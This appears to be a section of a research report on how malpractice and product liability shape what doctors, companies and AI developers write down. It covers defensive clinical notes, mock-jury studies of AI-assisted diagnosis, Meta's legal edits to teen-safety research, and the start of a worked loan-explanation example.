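Research suggests that defensive medicine raises spending by a few per cent, much less than politicians have claimed. Tom Price, a former US health secretary, has said that it accounts for as much as 26% of health spending, according to LaPointe in *Medical Liability Immunity Reduces Defensive Medicine, Costs by 5%*. In the military data, removing the right to sue altogether reduced inpatient spending by about 5%. The doctors in Rothberg's study classed 2.9% of costs as wholly defensive. These are different quantities, so their rough agreement may be luck, but both suggest a small, real effect. In a 2018 interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, Gruber also said that defensive medicine exists but has a limited effect on spending. The effect on diagnostic testing alone may be several times larger.

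Immunity changed doctors' behaviour in military hospitals, but near-immunity did not in Texas emergency departments, and this contrast is harder to explain. Habit is one possible explanation. *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, a survey of American neurosurgeons, warns that defensive practice becomes the new standard over time, and a doctor whose colleagues all order the scan may feel exposed without it, whatever the statute says. Habit should have affected military doctors too, yet Frakes and Gruber found that the same doctor treated active-duty patients less intensively than patients who could sue, so doctors do respond to the law when the difference in liability is clear enough.

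Removing legal risk probably does affect how much doctors test, but mainly when they can see that the risk is gone. A military doctor could tell from a patient's status whether that patient could sue. An emergency doctor in Texas could still be sued, and had to trust that a court would apply a new standard in her favour years later. A reform that only makes suits rarer or cheaper leaves doctors with most of their worry about being sued, as well as their other reasons for ordering a scan.

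## Whether malpractice risk changes what doctors write, and how far AI firms resemble them

Clinical notes are a closer match for AI explanations than tests such as brain scans are, because in a note the doctor records what she found, what she suspected and why she chose one treatment over another. The note is also written for colleagues but may end up in court, like the engineer's memo about epilepsy drugs. Notes that clinicians write mainly to protect themselves in a later dispute are called defensive documentation.

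### What clinicians say about their notes

*Defensive healthcare practice* (Lorenc, Khouja and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 17 qualitative studies of how the fear of lawsuits and complaints affects clinical work. Ten concerned childbirth. Seven came from the UK and only one from the United States. The change clinicians mentioned most often was writing more. Many agreed that defensive medicine was everywhere, but few could name a treatment it had altered, apart from caesarean sections. They were much surer that it had changed their paperwork. A midwife in New Zealand described writing "screeds and screeds to cover yourself", and family doctors in Denmark described writing long lists of the symptoms a patient did not have.

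Lawsuits were only part of the reason clinicians wrote more. Few spoke of a claim or complaint they had faced, and Lorenc and colleagues describe a diffuse fear that came as much from hearsay as from experience. In the Danish study every doctor had been through a complaint, yet complaints did not seem to drive changes in practice, perhaps because the doctors found most of them ridiculous. Targets and official guidance also added paperwork, and the Danish doctors objected to the records that government policy required for quality appraisal. Many clinicians were also afraid of harming someone. A midwife may write an extra page for all these reasons at once, so it can't be attributed to any one of them.

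A few clinicians reported that the risk of a claim had led them to put more effort into informing patients and obtaining their consent, as optimists about liability would expect.

In a newer study, *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, Yılmaz Başer, Başer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 128 specialists in emergency departments in Türkiye between April and June 2026. More than four-fifths said that worry about malpractice affected their record-keeping. Only 16% had faced a malpractice suit, but 78% had a colleague who had. Among doctors with such a colleague, 83% had reconsidered at least one medical decision because of a possible lawsuit, compared with 54% of the others. Oddly, the doctors who had faced a suit themselves were less likely than the rest to have reconsidered a decision, though there were only 21 of them.

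The organisers circulated the survey through open professional networks, so nobody knows how many doctors saw it, and those who worry about lawsuits were probably more likely to answer. The results also don't show how the doctors' notes changed, which a researcher would have to read the notes to find out. Military hospitals, where Frakes and Gruber compared treatment, would be a good place to do this because the same doctor writes about soldiers, who cannot sue, and their relatives, who can, but nobody appears to have tried. The evidence on notes is therefore weaker than the evidence on tests. Many clinicians say that legal fear makes them write more, but no one has measured how much more or whether the additions are informative.

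### When a longer note helps in court

Clinicians have some reason to think that their notes matter in malpractice claims. In April 2026 CRICO, an American malpractice insurer, published figures from Candello, a national collection of claims data. Among cases that closed without any payment to the patient, those with a documentation failure took longer and cost an average of $67,000 to defend, against $44,000 for the others. Among cases that ended in a payment, documentation failures made no significant difference to the cost or the time. CRICO suggests that the injury's severity and the doctor's clinical judgement probably matter more in those cases.

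A 2024 report from the same collection covered more than 65,000 cases that closed between 2014 and 2023. CRICO found a documentation failure in 20% of them, and such failures more than doubled the odds of a payment. Doubling the odds less than doubles the probability. If 30% of cases would otherwise end in a payment, doubling the odds from 30 to 70 to 60 to 70 raises that share to about 46%.

These figures do not show that longer notes protect doctors. A documentation failure usually means that something is missing or wrong. A careless doctor may also both treat patients badly and keep poor records, and better notes would not have protected her.

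Extra paperwork can fail to protect a doctor. *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice* (Ghaith, Moore and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient with a headache who left an emergency department before his tests were finished. He signed a form accepting the risks and died days later of a ruptured aneurysm. Despite the form, the court was not convinced that the doctor had properly explained the danger or tried hard enough to make him stay, and the verdict was $9 million. Templates that fill in normal findings automatically can also put errors in a chart, such as "no chest pain" for a patient who came in because of chest pain. A lawyer can use the mistake to portray the doctor as careless, even if it had no effect on the patient's care. Ghaith and colleagues chose their cases to teach doctors, so the cases can't show how often forms and templates fail.

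CRICO distinguishes between notes that inform the next clinician and notes worded for protection. An informative note covers the patient's situation, what the doctor thought was happening, the options, what she discussed with the patient, and why she chose as she did. A defensive writer also asks which wording will protect her best. CRICO considers that a legitimate question, but thinks both the patient's care and the doctor's legal defence can suffer when it becomes her main concern. Copied text and automatically imported data make the problem worse, because they lengthen the note and make the reasoning harder to find.

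Suppose a woman comes to an emergency department with a sudden headache, has a clear brain scan and goes home. One doctor might write this note:

> Patient presents with headache. Denies fever, neck stiffness, rash, weakness, numbness, visual change, seizure or trauma. Past history, medications and allergies reviewed. Alert and oriented. Cranial nerves intact. Normal power in all limbs. CT head: no acute abnormality. Differential diagnosis considered. Risks, benefits and alternatives of further investigation discussed at length. Patient verbalised understanding and declined. All questions answered. Advised to return if symptoms worsen.

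Another might write:

> The patient has a sudden, severe headache, and I am worried about a bleed. Her scan was clear, but a scan ten hours after onset can miss a small bleed. I advised a lumbar puncture to check for blood, but she refused because her last one left her in bed for a week. If she comes back, offer the lumbar puncture again first.

Every word of the longer note may be true, but a doctor who reads it the next day won't learn that her colleague suspected a bleed, or that the scan had not ruled one out. Jurors won't learn what the patient had refused, or why. The shorter note would help both the next doctor and the defence.

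The candid note also carries a legal risk that CRICO plays down. "I am worried about a bleed" proves what the doctor suspected. If she had sent the woman home without recommending the lumbar puncture, that sentence would have been the best evidence against her, and the longer note would have been safer. Candour protects a doctor who acted on her suspicion, just as the engineer's memo would help a company that had delayed the launch. An AI developer can also hide its reasoning behind length. For example, its system card can list dozens of tests that a model passed without explaining why the developer launched the model despite the one it failed.

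### How far a developer resembles a doctor

| | Doctor | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the plaintiff sues | Often the doctor by name, or the hospital | Usually the company, not the employee who wrote the document |
| Records | Must write a note on every patient | Largely chooses which internal tests to record |
| Freedom not to investigate | Limited, especially in an emergency | Considerable |
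| Insurance | Usually insured, often with advice on notes | Insurers have few past AI claims to learn from |
| People affected | Usually one patient per note | Possibly millions of users per model |
| Readers | Colleagues, the patient, insurers, lawyers | Colleagues for memos; customers, regulators, rivals and the press for system cards |

The analogy between doctors and AI firms is weakest on record-keeping. A doctor who fears legal risk writes more. She cannot write nothing, because she needs the note to treat the patient and a gap in it may count against her. A developer with the same fear can choose not to run a test, or not to record the result.

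Doctors also have less freedom than AI developers to avoid a problem. In the Turkish survey, more anxious doctors reported more assurance behavior, which in this study included writing fuller notes as well as ordering extra tests. The correlation was 0.38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between anxiety and avoidance was only 0.14, which could easily be chance. Yılmaz Başer and colleagues point out that emergency doctors generally have to see whoever comes in. A developer has more choice about what to investigate, so evidence from emergency medicine may understate how much a company would avoid.

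Doctors also face more personal risk than engineers do. A doctor may be sued by the patient she wrote about and could lose her licence. An engineer rarely faces either threat, so she has less reason to worry about writing candidly. But her employer's lawyers can set rules for everyone's writing. GM, for example, told staff to avoid "judgment words". A company may therefore respond less anxiously than a doctor but more systematically. It may also follow changes in the law more closely than emergency doctors in Texas did, because its legal department reads new rulings and can tell staff when the risk has changed.

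A document about an AI product matters more than a clinical note because the product affects more people. CRICO's two figures differ by $23,000 a case. If one memo about a chatbot added that much to the cost of defending each of 1,000 suits, the total would be $23 million before any damages. No single clinical note carries that kind of risk. Candour also has a greater benefit, because a memo that gets a fault fixed may prevent thousands of injuries.

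The cost of malpractice insurance is unlikely to be the main reason doctors write defensive notes. Doctors in the United States often buy their own cover, which is less common in the UK, yet British clinicians supplied much of the evidence in the review by Lorenc and colleagues. Insurers can tell doctors which records have helped or hurt in thousands of past cases. No one can yet do that for AI developers, so their lawyers have to guess and will probably advise caution.

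The analogy between doctors and AI firms is strongest for internal memos. Mansi and colleagues observe that a doctor's notes can become evidence in a malpractice suit, even though they are not legal information in themselves. The same is true of an engineer's memo. In both cases, colleagues need accurate information to do their jobs, which discourages vague writing. A system card has no comparable reader, because a vague one may leave customers worse off but the company can still do its own work.

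If doctors react to lawsuits against their colleagues, as one finding from medicine suggests, AI developers may react in much the same way. The suits against OpenAI could then affect what other AI companies write, even those that no one has sued.

### When jurors know what the AI advised

Doctors increasingly use AI to read scans and choose treatments, and the AI's advice can become evidence in a suit against them. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors. In the invented cases, a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. The researchers varied whether an AI had examined the scan, what it had found, and whether jurors learned how often it was wrong.

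| What jurors read about the brain bleed | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned its error rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The error rate in the third row is the false omission rate, the share of the AI's "clear" results that are wrong. If an AI clears 1,000 scans and 20 of them show a bleed, the rate is 2%. Bernstein thinks that jurors tend to assume AI is almost perfect, and that learning its error rate makes them more sympathetic to radiologists who disagree with it. Another explanation is possible for cases where the AI also missed the bleed, since jurors may take a low error rate as a sign that the bleed was unusually hard to see.

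Publishing the product's error rates could reduce the liability exposure of doctors who use it, so they have a legal reason to want disclosure. The developer's interest is less clear. A published rate, like any specific warning, can also help a plaintiff prove what the company knew, which could increase the developer's exposure.

The way a radiologist works with AI also affects blame. A 2026 follow-up used the same invented case as before, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result available, 74.7% of mock jurors sided with the patient, according to AJMC (2026). The share was 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. The first reading may have persuaded jurors that the radiologist had thought independently. Nobody has tested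 whether reading twice helps when the AI misses the problem too.

An experiment about treatment produced similar results. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) invented a case in which a chemotherapy dose harmed a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

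When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans gave an average rating of 5.45 to the doctor who accepted the advice and 4.74 to the one who rejected it. When it recommended the unusual dose, accepting scored 5.16 and rejecting 5.03, which the researchers treated as equivalent. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) had found the same pattern among 2,000 American adults. Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts. The German doctors also gave a higher rating to the doctor who accepted advice to use the standard dose (6.03) than to the one who rejected it (5.31).

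The differences are modest, and participants rated how reasonable a decision was without reaching a verdict. A doctor who rejected the standard dose had also departed from normal care, so her lower score isn't purely a penalty for ignoring the AI. Still, neither experiment supports the common worry that following AI advice gets doctors into legal trouble.

Some doctors seem to believe that following an AI is legally riskier than overruling it, although jurors in Bernstein's brain-bleed case punished overruling it most. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed ten physicians about an imaginary system that recommended drug doses. Most said they would disregard the AI if it disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to more liability. Three of the ten were unsure how AI would affect their usual ways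 of limiting legal risk. One worried that a lawyer might ask why she had rejected a recommendation and how well she knew the guidelines behind her decision. "I guess I'm a little concerned about how this data would be used," she said.

A small experiment suggests that such a record can change the decision itself. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked radiologists to judge the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart. In three sessions they saw results presented as an AI's, which the researchers had made wrong for 12 of the X-rays. Eight of the wrong results marked a healthy patient as abnormal. Radiologists ordered an unnecessary follow-up scan for these patients 51.4% of the time without AI, 80.5% when they thought the AI's result would be deleted, and 86.0% when they thought it would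 stay on file.

The researchers suppose that agreeing with an AI feels legally safer when its result is kept on record. But the analysis included only five radiologists, so the effect of keeping the result amounts to roughly two of 40 readings. The radiologists also knew that nobody could sue them over the experiment. If the effect is real, records that hospitals keep for accountability could make doctors less willing to correct the AI.

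### Explanations that shift blame to the doctor

When a doctor and an AI are wrong together, a court may have to divide the blame between the doctor and the manufacturer. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, argue that the answer depends partly on whether the AI gives reasons. They begin with an "Oracle" that gives a diagnosis and no explanation. A doctor who contradicts it when it is right bears the whole loss, *L*. If she follows it when it is wrong, she can blame the manufacturer for at least part of the loss and pays only a share, *S*. If the Oracle is right with probability *p*, the expected costs are

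following: (1 − *p*) × *S*

contradicting: *p* × *L*.

Following the AI is cheaper for the doctor whenever *p*, its chance of being right, is greater than *S*/(*S* + *L*). If the whole loss (*L*) is $1 million and her share (*S*) would be $250,000, the threshold is 20%. A doctor who cared only about lawsuits would therefore follow an AI that was wrong most of the time. This example overstates the effect, because it leaves out what she knows about the patient and because regulators would be unlikely to approve such an inaccurate product. But it shows how an unexplained result can encourage doctors to agree with an AI to protect themselves from lawsuits.

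Wei and colleagues' alternative is an "AI Colleague" that explains its conclusions fully. Because the doctor can check the reasoning, they expect the law to hold her responsible for a wrong decision. Checking is worthwhile only if she is good at it. In their model, with an AI that is right 70% of the time, she needs half the diligence of a perfect doctor if the explanation is complete, and about 81% if the explanation is only half as good.

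The manufacturer would remain liable mainly when the explanation misrepresented how the system had reached its conclusion and a careful doctor could not have noticed. It would therefore have a legal reason to provide explanations and make them accurate. Such explanations could both protect the manufacturer and help the patient. But all ten physicians whom Mansi and Riedl interviewed worried that doctors would rely on AI without thinking critically, and one thought this would be especially tempting on busy days. If courts ignored how busy doctors are, an explanation that a doctor had no time to read would still shift the blame to her.

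Jurors may shift some of an AI's blame to the victim or the user even without any AI explanation. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) described invented accidents, including one involving a weight-loss plan, to 199 Americans and asked them to divide the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. About 36% of the participants assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. Some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user in between 27% and 73% of the judgements that had blamed it, depending on the method of calculation.

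None of these accidents happened in a clinic, but a doctor who consults an AI is its user. If real juries behave the same way, doctors and patients will take some of the blame for faulty products. Developers would then have less to fear from their own records, but less reason to find out how often their products fail.

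## Whether company lawyers change what researchers report

Company lawyers can change what someone else has written, whereas a doctor who fears a lawsuit words her own note. The lawyers' requests sometimes survive in drafts and chat messages. The most detailed public record of this comes from lawsuits against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. It concerns research on teenagers who use social media, so it is evidence about AI only by analogy. But Meta's researchers were in much the same position as the engineer with the memo about epilepsy drugs. They had evidence of a danger in their employer's product, and plaintiffs were already looking for such evidence.

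### Four documents at Meta

The District of Columbia sued Meta over teenagers' mental health in October 2023, under the District's consumer protection law. During discovery, Meta handed over four documents in which researchers discussed advice from the company's lawyers. The District's lawyers warned Meta that the documents might be privileged, and Meta took them back. The District then asked the court to make Meta return them.

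Judge Yvonne Williams read the documents privately and ruled for the District on 23 October 2025. The documents date from November 2022 to July 2023, according to the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. In two of them, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of their research showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those parts. Another concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The last was about a presentation to executives on the harmful content teenagers saw. Williams noted that the lawyers had explicitly advised researchers to "remove", "block", "limit" and "update" their research.

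All four are messages between researchers about what lawyers had told them, so they may not report the advice exactly. Meta argued that the messages were privileged but did not dispute their accuracy.

Privilege exists so that clients will speak frankly to their lawyers, who can then talk them out of breaking the law. That reason doesn't apply when a client uses a lawyer's help to break the law, so such communications lose their protection under the crime-fraud exception. In the District of Columbia, the side seeking them must show probable cause to believe that the client consulted a lawyer for help with a crime or fraud and that the advice was misused. The exception also covers other misconduct that is "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system".

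Williams relied on this broad wording. By October 2022, before the date of the earliest document, Meta already faced a large group of federal suits over young users. Williams thought that lawyers who then told researchers to change their work to limit Meta's liability were helping to obscure facts that another court had to decide.

In a footnote, the judge limited her ruling to probable cause, meaning enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe that misconduct had occurred. She was not asked to decide whether Meta acted on its lawyers' advice to commit a crime, fraud or other misconduct. The order is therefore good evidence that researchers received such advice, but it does not prove that anyone deleted a finding.

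### Why judges in California disagreed

Meta called these "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said that nobody had deleted or destroyed research findings (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*). The company asked Williams to reconsider, but she refused in January 2026, saying that Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). Later that month, two California courts considered the same four documents and declined to apply the exception.

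One of them was the federal court handling the large group of suits. Peter Kang, the magistrate judge who decided its discovery disputes, agreed that a lawyer's advice to destroy evidence, or to alter it irreversibly, would not be protected, but he found that this had not happened. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) quotes his ruling at length. In the first two documents, staff had discussed changing the proposal for a study called MYST but had apparently left the wording alone. In the third, lawyers discussed how to redesign the study. In the fourth, staff had changed their slides after lawyers suggested edits, but Meta still had the earlier versions.

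Kang let Meta keep the lawyers' advice secret but ordered it to hand over the versions from before and after that advice. He warned that his reasoning would no longer hold if the earlier versions did not exist. In May he again refused to apply the exception, this time to an employee's messages with lawyers who had urged changes to a slide deck. He also ordered Meta to produce the original deck, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). That order became public in June.

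The two judges applied different law. Kang pointed out that the federal test in California is not identical to the District's, and some courts require proof that misconduct was more likely than not, which is harder to show than probable cause. Williams asked why the lawyers had wanted the changes, while Kang mainly asked whether the plaintiffs could still see what had changed.

Suppose that after the family in the epilepsy example sues, a company lawyer tells the engineer to replace "4 of 200 test conversations" with "some conversations". The family would get both versions of the memo under Kang's approach but not the lawyer's message, while under Williams's approach they might get the message too and could show the jury why the number had disappeared.

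Kang's remedy is useful to anyone studying how liability affects explanations, because a draft from before the lawyers' edits comes close to what the firm would have written if it faced less liability. The match is imperfect, because employees who expect a lawyer to read their work may leave things out of the first draft.

The other California ruling, from a state court in Los Angeles, held that the privilege still covers lawyers' advice on the direction of a client's future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. By that reasoning, a lawyer could advise the chatbot company not to run the 200 conversations, and the family would probably never see the advice.

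### The business groups' warning

Meta asked the District's appeals court to step in, and business groups supported it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, a trade group for online businesses, argued in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) that Williams had treated ordinary legal work as misconduct. Lawyers often stop employees from presenting one person's speculation as the company's conclusion, or from writing "this is negligence" when they mean that something went wrong. Almost any such advice makes a later case harder to prove, so a court that calls that effect obfuscation could remove the privilege from all such advice.

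The Chamber also warned that companies unsure whether their lawyers' advice will stay private may not ask for it, and may censor themselves more heavily instead. It added that plaintiffs could demand lawyers' messages in every case involving alleged fraud, and so push companies into settlements. In another brief, *In re Meta Platforms, Inc and Instagram, LLC v. District of Columbia*, the group Lawyers for Civil Justice objected that Williams had not identified an actual crime or fraud that Meta had hired lawyers to further.

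The objection about vagueness is strong, because Williams's reasoning does not clearly distinguish a lawyer who corrects an exaggeration from one who removes an accurate but damaging number. The Chamber predicted self-censorship but offered no measurements, so its prediction is harder to assess.

The Chamber cited a guide for company lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell* to show how normal the advice is. This helps Meta legally, since common advice is less likely to be misconduct. But it also supports the view that liability makes firms write defensively, because by the Chamber's account, lawyers across American business routinely shape internal documents with future plaintiffs in mind.

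On 16 July 2026, the appeals court denied Meta's request for a writ of mandamus, an exceptional order that corrects a lower court before a case is over. The judges said they could grant it only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to further a fraud, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). Williams's order therefore stood, but the appeals court did not rule that it was correct.

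### What the jury in Oakland saw

In August 2026 a group of states took Meta to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. The states wanted to call Jason Sattizahn, who had done safety research in Meta's virtual reality division, as a witness. He had told a New Mexico jury that a company lawyer was present "at every single stage of research" and had the final word on how he did the research. He told another jury, in Tennessee, that Meta had asked him to delete survey data about child sexual exploitation, according to the legal news service MLex (2026).

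This was sworn testimony, but it came from one former employee. Gonzalez Rogers said he could describe specific instances of interference but not criticize the process as a whole. She noted that another former employee, Arturo Bejar, had never testified that anyone asked him to change his research.

On 21 August the judge declined to bar Sattizahn from discussing Meta's lawyers. She said a lawyer who comments on ongoing research is giving business advice, which is not privileged, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). She said she would consider each communication separately, and upheld Meta's privilege claim over one exhibit. She also questioned whether research on virtual reality was relevant to a case about social media. She said a witness might still describe what a report contained before a lawyer changed it, even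 if the lawyer's instruction was privileged. The states then asked her to make Meta review all its privilege claims again (Law360's *AGs Want Meta's Privilege Claims Reviewed In Bellwether Trial*).

On 25 August she overruled Kang about a chat from 7 July 2023, and the jury saw the full text that day. The chat appears to be one of the four documents in the D.C. order, because the date and subject match. It was between members of an Instagram team working on teenagers' well-being, who were preparing slides for Instagram head Adam Mosseri and another executive. At least six lawyers were editing the slides, according to MLex (2026).

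The lawyers changed a statement that teenagers and parents were "worried" about social media to say that they "care deeply" about it. They also removed figures showing that teenagers saw content about bullying, suicide, hate and nudity at 1.5 times the adult rate, and content about eating disorders at 2.5 times. One employee guessed that the lawyers did not want a "paper trail" leading to two executives who might have to testify. She then pasted an in-house lawyer's instruction that the slides should be "buttoned up so there's no litigation exposure risk" for them.

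This is the clearest example on record of lawyers changing an internal explanation because of legal risk. The lawyer gave the reason at the time, and the jury learned what the slides had said before the change. The concern about executives also makes legal sense, because under California's rule on punitive damages, a figure known only to the research team is less dangerous to the company than one that reaches Mosseri.

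Meta's witnesses gave a different account. Mosseri said he had not known about the chat, had never encouraged staff to bring him less information, and understood legal review as meant to give executives the best information possible. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, had written in the chat that the edits "could change the outcome of the discussions". In court he said that "worried" and "care deeply" meant the same thing, and that when lawyers took material out of the beginning of the deck, his team made sure it appeared later. The meeting with Mosseri went ahead and led to Teen Accounts, a set of protections Instagram launched in 2024.

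If Fogu is right, the executives may have learned everything the researchers wanted to tell them. Someone could check this by comparing the original slides with the ones Mosseri saw. The jury never gave a verdict. On 26 August Meta agreed to settle with nearly every state for up to $17.1 billion, about $5 billion of which depends on rivals accepting similar terms. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

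The District of Columbia joined the settlement, which still needed court approval, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). A judge in that case is now unlikely to decide whether the lawyers' advice was misconduct. The settlement will give outsiders some of the information the researchers had. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data and internal documents, though the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Meta will also share data from consenting users with a new research foundation, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*.

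Bad publicity, as well as legal risk, put pressure on Meta's research. In September 2021, during a public scandal over leaked documents, Mark Zuckerberg asked senior managers whether the company should stop studying harm to users' mental health (Hughes and Swift 2026, *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show*). Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* reports that school districts suing Meta allege it dropped a 2020 project after finding that people who left Facebook for a week felt less depressed and anxious. According to their filing, Meta said internally that media coverage had tainted the results. That worry is reasonable when participants know they have stopped using Facebook, but a company could also use it as an excuse. Neither episode shows that lawyers were involved, and both fit the view that reputation matters more than lawsuits.

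### General Motors and Google

GM's training gave staff a general list of words to avoid, whereas Meta's lawyers edited particular slides. The criticism of GM came from the federal car-safety regulator, NHTSA (2014), rather than a judge. When it announced the ignition-switch settlement, the agency said that GM "desperately needs to rethink the corporate philosophy" behind such training. GM admitted in NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014) that it had broken the law on reporting defects. It also promised to train staff in proper documentation and encourage them to discuss safety, according to Foley & Lardner's *NHTSA and GM Agree to Resolve Timeliness Claims*.

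Two months before the consent order, GM hired an outside lawyer, Anton Valukas, to investigate the delay. He reported in June 2014 that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want them to. Such a belief can change what people write even if no lawyer has asked them to change it, and there is then no earlier draft for a plaintiff to find.

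Google's guidance concerned competition law. The US Justice Department, which sued the company over its dominance of internet search, accused it of teaching employees to copy a lawyer into sensitive messages, mark them as privileged and ask for advice whether or not they needed it. The training was called "Communicate with Care". A company can use the privileged label to withhold an ordinary business message until someone challenges the claim.

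Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, wrote that he was "taken aback by the lengths to which Google goes" to avoid leaving a paper trail. He thought the company had trained its staff "rather effectively" not to create damaging evidence. He imposed no penalty because it would not have affected his decision on liability. In 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, who heard a separate case about Google's advertising technology, wrote that the company's misuse of attorney-client privilege might well deserve sanctions. She imposed none because the government had proved enough from other documents. Another company's lawyers could conclude that judges may criticize such practices but are unlikely to penalize them.

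### The thin record on AI developers

No public record appears to show an AI developer's safety study or system card both before and after a lawyer's edits, and no court appears to have ruled on such edits. States are now suing over claims about safety, so lawyers almost certainly read system cards before companies publish them. But they may change nothing, or may remove a reassuring claim that the tests don't support.

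The closest court records are about copyright. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, writers sued the company for training AI models on their books and argued that the crime-fraud exception applied to some of its legal communications. The trial judge agreed to a private inspection, noting that the bar for one is "relatively low" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Motion for Relief from Nondispositive Order of the Magistrate Judge*). In September 2025 a magistrate judge inspected one disputed document and refused to apply the exception (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Discovery Order*). Meta's opponents in copyright litigation also complained that it had withheld dozens of documents as legal advice from unnamed lawyers, including a chat between a research manager and an engineer. These disputes show that legal advice circulates among people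 who build AI models, but not whether lawyers change findings about danger.

Although Meta also develops AI, its treatment of research on teenagers does not settle whether lawyers change what its AI researchers report. Sattizahn's account, if accurate, suggests that lawyers were involved in research on virtual reality as well as social media. But he left in April 2024, and no researcher who worked on Meta's AI models appears to have given similar testimony.

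The staff at Google DeepMind and OpenAI who described pressure not to publish attributed it to competition and public relations, but they may not have known if a lawyer had objected. Former staff may also be unable to speak freely. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then released former staff from these terms.

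California's suit over the Hugging Face attack could produce better evidence. OpenAI's August report on the attack covers the same events as the complaint, so the state could ask for earlier drafts and compare them with the published version. OpenAI would probably claim privilege over its lawyers' comments, but under the approach Kang and Gonzalez Rogers took, it might still have to hand over the drafts.

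### Why court files mostly describe firms that were sued

Almost everything known about lawyers' edits comes from companies that ended up in court, which may not be typical. In an invented example, lawyers rewrite safety findings at 30 of 100 firms. Rewriting leaves some dangers unfixed, so plaintiffs sue 6 of those 30 firms but only 4 of the other 70. Outsiders who see the files of the ten sued firms find rewriting at six, and might conclude that 60% of all firms do it when the true figure is 30%.

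Plaintiffs also choose which of a firm's files to show. One of the four Meta documents has the serial number 01392318, which suggests that the company had handed over more than a million pages. The four documents show that Meta's lawyers sometimes sought to change research, but nobody outside the company knows how many studies they read and left unchanged. All four date from after people had begun to sue Meta over young users, and lawyers may be much less cautious at a company that has never been sued.

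Court files can also miss lawyers' changes to research. If a lawyer persuades a company not to start a study, there is no earlier version to compare, and if the lawyer gave that advice by telephone, there may be no record of it.

Whistleblowers can disclose documents without a lawsuit. Hughes (2026) reports in *Former Meta employees who shared documents crucial to US AGs' cases* that former employees who took and shared documents were crucial to the states' cases against Meta. But people usually risk doing so when they think their employer has done something wrong. Sattizahn said he began downloading files on the trip to Germany when Meta asked him to delete the survey data.

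Cases where a lawyer reads a damaging result and leaves it in will therefore rarely appear in either kind of record. This may have happened with OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack, which included warnings that OpenAI itself had missed, but outsiders would need to see the drafts to find out.

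## How many explanations one AI decision allows

Software can compute several accurate explanations of the same loan denial, and the lender can send the applicant whichever one it prefers. When lawyers edit a researcher's slides, a court can compare the versions, but a lender that chooses among explanations may have no edits for a court to examine.

These explanations are usually post-hoc, meaning a separate method computes them after the model produces its output. Feature attribution assigns each input, such as income or late payments, a share of the score. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision.

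### One applicant, two main reasons

Suppose a lender uses this formula and approves anyone who scores at least 15:

score = 0.5 × income − 4 × late payments − 3 × area risk.

Income is in thousands of dollars, and area risk is the lender's rating of the neighbourhood, from 0 (safest) to 10. The applicant earns $40,000, has made two late payments and lives in an area rated 5. Her score is 20 − 8 − 15 = −3, so the lender rejects her.

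To explain this by feature attribution, the lender compares her with a reference applicant who passed. For each factor, it multiplies the difference between the two applicants by the factor's weight in the formula. If the reference applicant earns $50,000, income contributes 0.5 × (40 − 50) = −5 points.

| Reference applicant | Income | Late payments | Area risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns $50,000, one late payment, area rated 2 | −5 | −4 | −9 | −18 |
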